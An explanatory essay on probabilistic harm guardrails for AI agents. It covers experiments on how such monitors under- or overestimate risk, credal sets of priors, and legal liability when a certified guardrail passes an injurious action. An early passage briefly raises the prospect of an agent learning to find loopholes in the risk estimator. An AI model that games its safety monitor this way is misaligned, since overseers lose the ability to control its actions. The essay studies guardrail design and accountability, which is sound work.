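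They compared the guardrails based on the two propositions with one that averages over the posterior, as in the original worked example, and an idealized one that uses the true probability. The Proposition 4.5 guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very few actions and the agent often blew up. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α, even though the game violates the assumptions of Proposition 3.3.

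Even the cheating guardrail let many agents blow up when the threshold was 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of blowing up, so knowing the true probability doesn't make up for a lax threshold.

The researchers also checked how often the figure from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true probability. The true list always has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee of 95% requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing. When α was large, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the proposition requires, but less dangerous actions accounted for that result. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, it usually underestimated the harm. An agency that tested a guardrail by counting how often it overestimated harm could therefore approve one that failed on the actions it most needed to stop.

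In this game the researchers could guarantee the minimum prior because they had put the true theory on the list. The harms were also common. The experiment can't show how the method would behave at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, or with a network that only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

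### Who chose the set?

The designers could keep a set of priors instead of fixing one prior and keeping a set of theories. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set a *credal set* and use it to represent opinions too vague for a single number. A cautious guardrail would calculate the harm probability for every prior in the set and allow an action only if all the results were below the threshold.

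If the set contains every prior for R from 0.01 to 0.3, the harm probability ranges from about 3 to 86 in a million, and the action passes. If the set extends to 0.4, the highest harm probability is about 130 in a million, and the guardrail blocks the action. The designers no longer have to defend 0.1 as their opinion, but they do have to explain why the upper limit should be below one third.

Lund and Iyer's proposal for forensic evidence shows how someone might choose a set of distributions responsibly. In one example, they ask whether glass fragments found on a suspect came from a broken window. The answer depends on how the refractive index of glass varies between windows, and they have measurements of 2,269 pieces. They draw a 95% confidence band around these data and count every distribution that stays inside it as plausible, instead of choosing the one that fits best.

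Lund and Iyer admit that such a criterion is personal, because someone has to pick the test and the 95% level, and other people might pick differently. But once a person has stated the criterion, anyone can check which models meet it. Lund and Iyer add that one should choose the criterion before applying it to the case, without regard to the results it would permit. They also think explaining why the models outside the set are unreasonable matters more than explaining why those in it are reasonable.

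The designers of a guardrail could follow the same advice, but they would have less evidence to guide them. A sample of glass can rule out many distributions, while the record of 390 harmless actions can't rule out any prior for R, because a prior is what people start with before they look at the record.

A credal set can also belong to a group. The two assessors whose priors are 0.1 and 0.5 could use a set that contains both priors and everything in between. Neither would have to accept a compromise she doesn't believe, and the guardrail would block the action because one of them would block it. In effect, each assessor has a veto. This works if both are sensible. If the agency added a third assessor whose prior for R was 0.99, the guardrail would allow an action only after about 920 harmless ones in a row, so whoever appointed the assessors would have a large influence on what the machine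 could do.

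## Who answers for the number when harm occurs?

Suppose an agency certifies the system from the worked example and a hospital installs it. The guardrail allows an action after computing a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000, and the action injures a patient. The patient's lawyer asks who believed that number, but none of the parties did. The developers chose the prior of 0.1 as a compromise, the agency accepted the result for licensing purposes, and the hospital trusted the agency.

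The injury doesn't prove that anyone acted wrongly, since improbable things sometimes happen, but it does change the odds between the theories. The harm was 10,000 times as probable under R as under S, so the odds of R rise from 1:450 to about 22:1. If the developers ran the calculation again, R would have a posterior of about 96% and the next such action would have a harm probability of about 1 in 100. The lawyer has to ask what everyone involved did with the evidence they had before the injury, which was only a record of 390 harmless actions, and not judge them as if they had known these new figures.

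### What each person could have done wrong

Suppose the certificate required every action to pass two checks. The first averaged the theories' harm probabilities and gave 2.3 in 100,000. The second took the highest harm probability in a plausible set of theories and gave 1 in a million, because the cut-off α was 0.01, high enough to exclude R from the set.

| Act | Who did it | What the lawyer might show |
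|---|---|---|
| Chose the prior of 0.1 for R | The developer's modelling team | They tried several priors and kept one that let the product pass |
| Assembled the record | The developer's data team | They left out an incident report |
| Set α at 0.01 | The developer's safety engineers | They had no reason for accepting a chance of up to 10% of dropping R if it was true |
| Set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 | The legislature | It ignored how many actions the system would take |
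| Signed the certificate | The head of the agency | She vouched for tests that nobody had run |
| Relied on the certificate | The hospital | It used the system for actions unlike those in the record |

The lawyer can establish all of these faults without finding out anyone's credence in harm. People's beliefs may still be useful evidence. If a modeller had emailed a colleague to say that R was as likely as not, that would suggest she knew the prior was too low. But the team would also be at fault if it had picked the prior to get a pass without ever forming an opinion about R.

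The legislature's mistake is easy to overlook because the threshold applies to each action separately. If the hospital's system takes 10,000 independent actions a year, each with a risk of harm just under 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm that year is about 63%. Legislators usually answer to voters for a choice like this, not to the patient.

The lawyer also has to connect a fault to the injury. If the missing incident report was five times as likely under R as under S, including it would have blocked the action, and so would setting α at 0.001. But suppose the modelling team's only mistake was to use 0.1 when its evidence supported 0.2. With 0.2, the harm probability would have been about 5 in 100,000 and the action would still have passed, so the team's carelessness did not cause this patient's injury.

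### The case for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine can learn, there may be no one to hold responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manual describes how the machine will behave. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

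A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

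The guardrail's network fits his description fairly well, even if its training stops before anyone installs it. Its developers can't inspect a list of everything it has learned, and they couldn't have predicted what it would return for this action.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified a different difficulty in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes her, return to the four barriers to accountability she described, this time for machine learning. One is "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to attribute an outcome to any of them. Developers may also treat bugs as unavoidable, people may blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, and companies may own software without accepting liability for it. ("Ownership" here means property and has nothing to do with believing a probability.)

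Nissenbaum's best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks used in earlier models and relied on software that contained errors, and it was slow to accept that the machine was at fault. Many people had done something wrong, and Nissenbaum worries that in such cases each can blame someone else, whereas Matthias worries that there may be nobody to blame.

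### Authoring, vouching and deploying

Matthias's argument is convincing about the particular wait on the 34th floor, but less so about the decision to sell the lifts. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. For a guardrail, it is arguably the main point, because the developers knew before they released the network that it would make errors they couldn't foresee. We blame someone for driving with her eyes shut even though she can't foresee which pedestrian she will hit.

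People can be responsible for what they controlled, even if they neither predicted the system's output nor believed it. The modelling team chose the prior and could have chosen another. The head of the agency vouched for the assessment, which invited the hospital to rely on it. The hospital deployed the system and could have kept a nurse in charge of the riskiest actions.

Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no senior pathologist. He says it is useless to demand that an expert check each diagnosis, because a place with an expert wouldn't need the program. People can't review each of a guardrail's decisions either, because it has to check outputs faster than they can. But somebody still decided that an unsupervised program was better than none, and that person can explain the decision.

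If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame for the injury. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents and notes that societies spread the cost through taxation and insurance, so the patient can still be compensated. He also describes a sense of responsibility in which a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. The head of the agency can explain to the patient why she thought the record was genuine and the list of theories adequate, even if she had no opinion about the figure of 2.3 in 100,000.

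The law offers a partial answer to the problem of many hands. When several people's faults combine to cause one injury, many legal systems let the victim recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. This helps only if at least one of them was at fault, and a group can produce an unreasonable result even when each person's contribution was reasonable.

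### When the law asks what someone believed

A speaker's belief in what she said matters most when a court has to decide whether she deceived anyone. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tram company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. The House of Lords held that the directors hadn't committed fraud, because they honestly believed the statement, even if they had been careless.

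The closest American guide to stated probabilities is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc., et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. It said so in a registration statement, which a company files before selling securities. The government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks, and pension funds sued. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's holding that an opinion could make a company liable merely by turning out to be wrong. An opinion counts as an untrue statement of fact only if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it or it contains a false factual claim. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains this rule in *Omnicare and GAAP-Based Numerical Opinions* (2015), which concerns numerical estimates made under US accounting rules.

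A company can be liable even for a sincere opinion if it leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume, according to another law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension* (2015). The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion.

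These rules cover statements to investors, so they would apply directly only if the developer put the harm probability in a registration statement. They still show how much the wording matters. Compare two sentences:

> We believe the probability of harm is 2.3 in 100,000.

> Our model returned a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000.

If nobody at the company held that credence, the first sentence would be insincere and the company could be liable for it. The second would be true, but it could still mislead readers if the company concealed that it had tried several priors and reported the one that passed. The sincerity test therefore gives the company a reason not to claim the number as its own, and a company with good lawyers will probably choose the second sentence.

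California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, but exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might split the prior evenly between two theories because it had listed two, and sincerely believe the resulting probability. It would then be stating that probability in good faith, but might still have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

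### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence case, an honest opinion is no defence. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a hayrick near the edge of his land. Neighbours repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The rick caught fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

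This standard doesn't eliminate probabilities, but it changes whose they are. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the patient's injury costs 50 million dollars, and a human review that would have prevented it costs 3,000 dollars. With P at 2.3 in 100,000, the expected loss is 1,150 dollars and the developer needn't pay for the review. With P at 2.0 in 10,000, the figure for a prior of 0.5, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars and leaving out the review was negligent.

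The court can't settle this by finding out what the developer believed. It has to decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated from what this one knew or should have known. This imaginary person resembles the idealized agent, except that she is only reasonably careful and need not be perfectly rational, and a judge or jury speaks for her. Two juries might give her different priors. (In practice, courts seldom ask a jury to do the multiplication.)

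Product liability depends even less on anyone's state of mind. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided she shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

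Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Here, too, the test is what knowledge was available, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence might succeed if nobody had thought of theory R, but it would fail if R had appeared in a published paper that the modelling team hadn't read.

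Courts would still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a guardrail, though nobody can reasonably expect it to stop every harm. A lawyer could argue that an α of 0.001 would have blocked the action. The manufacturer would reply that this threshold would also have blocked every earlier action of this kind, most of them useful, and wouldn't have allowed any until 469 in a row had been harmless.

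Certifiers' liability varies more. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that passengers' families couldn't sue the government over the certification of an airliner that later caught fire. Officials had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work, and the Court treated the decision to spot-check as a policy choice that the law protects. Private certifiers may be more exposed. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. She claimed that the magazine had vouched for the shoes without proper checks, and she didn't have to show that anyone there had an opinion about how slippery they were.

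Legislators can change these incentives. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have helped developers of certified AI systems defend themselves against some claims for injury or property damage. An early version of another, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. If a certificate protects the developer from the patient's claim, it matters more that the patient can hold the certifier to account.

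### DNA-matching software as a precedent

Criminal courts already deal with numbers that no witness could have worked out without a program. When a DNA sample is tiny or mixes several people's DNA, laboratories use programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele to interpret it. Testing the sample produces peaks of various heights, some of which are only noise. The program estimates how probable the peaks are if the defendant contributed to the sample and how probable they are if he didn't, and reports the ratio.

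Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele had assessed the same item. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA to it, STRmix by a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele by 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If a juror's other evidence makes her think the odds are 100 to 1 that he did contribute, she should still think it about 81% likely given the STRmix ratio, but only about 1 in 12,000 given even the lowest TrueAllele ratio.

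The dispute that followed was largely about inputs. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template*, reply that the two programs had received different data. John Buckleton, who co-wrote the reply, helped to develop STRmix. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, makes the same argument in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*, which explains that STRmix applies a height threshold to the peaks while TrueAllele uses all the peak data. Buckleton and Cybergenetics both have a commercial or professional interest in the programs' reputation. But if they are right, much of the difference comes from someone's decision about which peaks to leave out. A lawyer can ask that person for her reasons, and she can give them without having any opinion about whether the ratio should be 24 or a million.

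Thompson concludes that this kind of analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and recommends testing the programs on samples of known origin that closely resemble the evidence. Forensic scientists can make such samples in a laboratory, but the makers of a guardrail would have to rely on staged cases for the most serious harms.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth argues that a program's claim isn't always just its programmer's claim repeated, because the programmer may never have made it and may be unable to make it herself. Cross-examining the programmer therefore can't fully replace testing the program. Roth recommends other safeguards, such as letting the other side try the software with different inputs before trial. The patient's lawyer could test the guardrail this way and would soon find that a prior above one third reverses the verdict.

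### The proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have been considering a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which went out for public comment in August 2025. Under that draft, a party offering a machine's conclusion without an expert would have to show that the conclusion met the standards for expert testimony. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but recommended no action for now. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

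The rule is still not in force. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (National Law Review) reports that the committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June 2026. The advisory committee consulted experts in Boston on 15 October, and *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes their difficulty in distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

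The draft still illustrates how a court might treat a probability that nobody holds. Suppose the hospital offers the 2.3 in 100,000 figure at trial as evidence that the risk was small. Under the revised draft, it would have to show that the figure was based on sufficient data and reliable methods. Furman writes that an AI process can't be cross-examined, and the committee acknowledges in its draft note that this remains a concern even after a judge admits the evidence. The committee also advises judges to exclude the output of an inexplicable process in most cases. But a party could overcome this by having an expert explain how the machine was trained and show that it has a low error rate, even if neither the expert nor the machine believes the output.

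The hospital's record is too short to establish the error rate. It would take about 30,000 harmless trials to support the claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and the hospital has 390.

### A signature for every input

One way to make people answerable for a computed number is to have a named person sign for each input, with reasons and a range of values she would consider defensible. Lawyers already sign to take responsibility for text they haven't written themselves. In November 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed that the rules should require a specific lawyer to be identified as responsible for documents such as written arguments, at least where AI is involved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI For Preparing* (2026) explains that the Council saw no need for lawyers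 to declare that they had used AI.

In a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion, an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, although the court had not ordered him to. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) recounts that the opposing lawyer later told the jury the expert had signed a report that was 90% written by AI. The expert had to answer for the report because he had signed it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

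To see how signatures would affect the guardrail, suppose three people sign for the inputs to the averaging calculation. The third is responsible for the record of 390 earlier actions and thinks up to 90 of them may not be comparable with the proposed action.

| Input | Signed value | Signed range | Highest harm probability in that range, with the other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for R | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.25 | about 6.7 in 100,000 |
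| Risk of harm according to R | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | about 7.8 in 100,000 |
| Comparable harmless actions | 390 | 300 to 390 | about 5.5 in 100,000 |

Each signatory can truthfully say that no value in her range would, on its own, have changed the verdict. But if any two of the inputs take their least favourable values, the harm probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 and the action fails. If all three inputs do, the probability is about 3.5 in 10,000. After the injury, each signatory could defend her signature, but nobody would have explained to the patient why the guardrail passed an action that the signatories' combined doubts gave good reason to block.

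The signatures make people accountable for the parts but not for the total, so someone also has to sign for the combination. She would be like the leader of an earthquake study, who must make sure the team takes ownership of the whole model. Even if she didn't believe that the probability is 2.3 in 100,000, she would have to answer for whether she calculated the joint range, whether she told the agency about it, and why she let the system operate when the top of that range was above the threshold.

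Her job gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are 100, each of which could raise or lower the harm probability by about 10%. If all the errors point the same way, the result is off by a factor of nearly 14,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of less than three. Whether they are independent is a judgement about the whole system, and none of the 100 signatories has made it. If the signatories all trained at the same laboratory or consulted the same language model, there is reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

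A signatory who fears a lawsuit can protect herself by giving a very wide range, which makes the joint range useless. Her employer would prefer a narrow one because it wants the product to pass. An auditor can check the record against hospital files, but a prior has no true value to check it against, so the reasons for it matter more than its range. Companies may also give the job of signing to junior staff who have no power to change anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

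With the broad prior that Bengio and colleagues propose, nobody could sign for each theory's prior, but someone could sign for the rule that generates the priors and explain why she chose it and the programming language. The person who signs for the combination could not calculate a joint range over all those theories either. She could only state which tests the team had run and what it could not examine, and take responsibility for deploying the system anyway.
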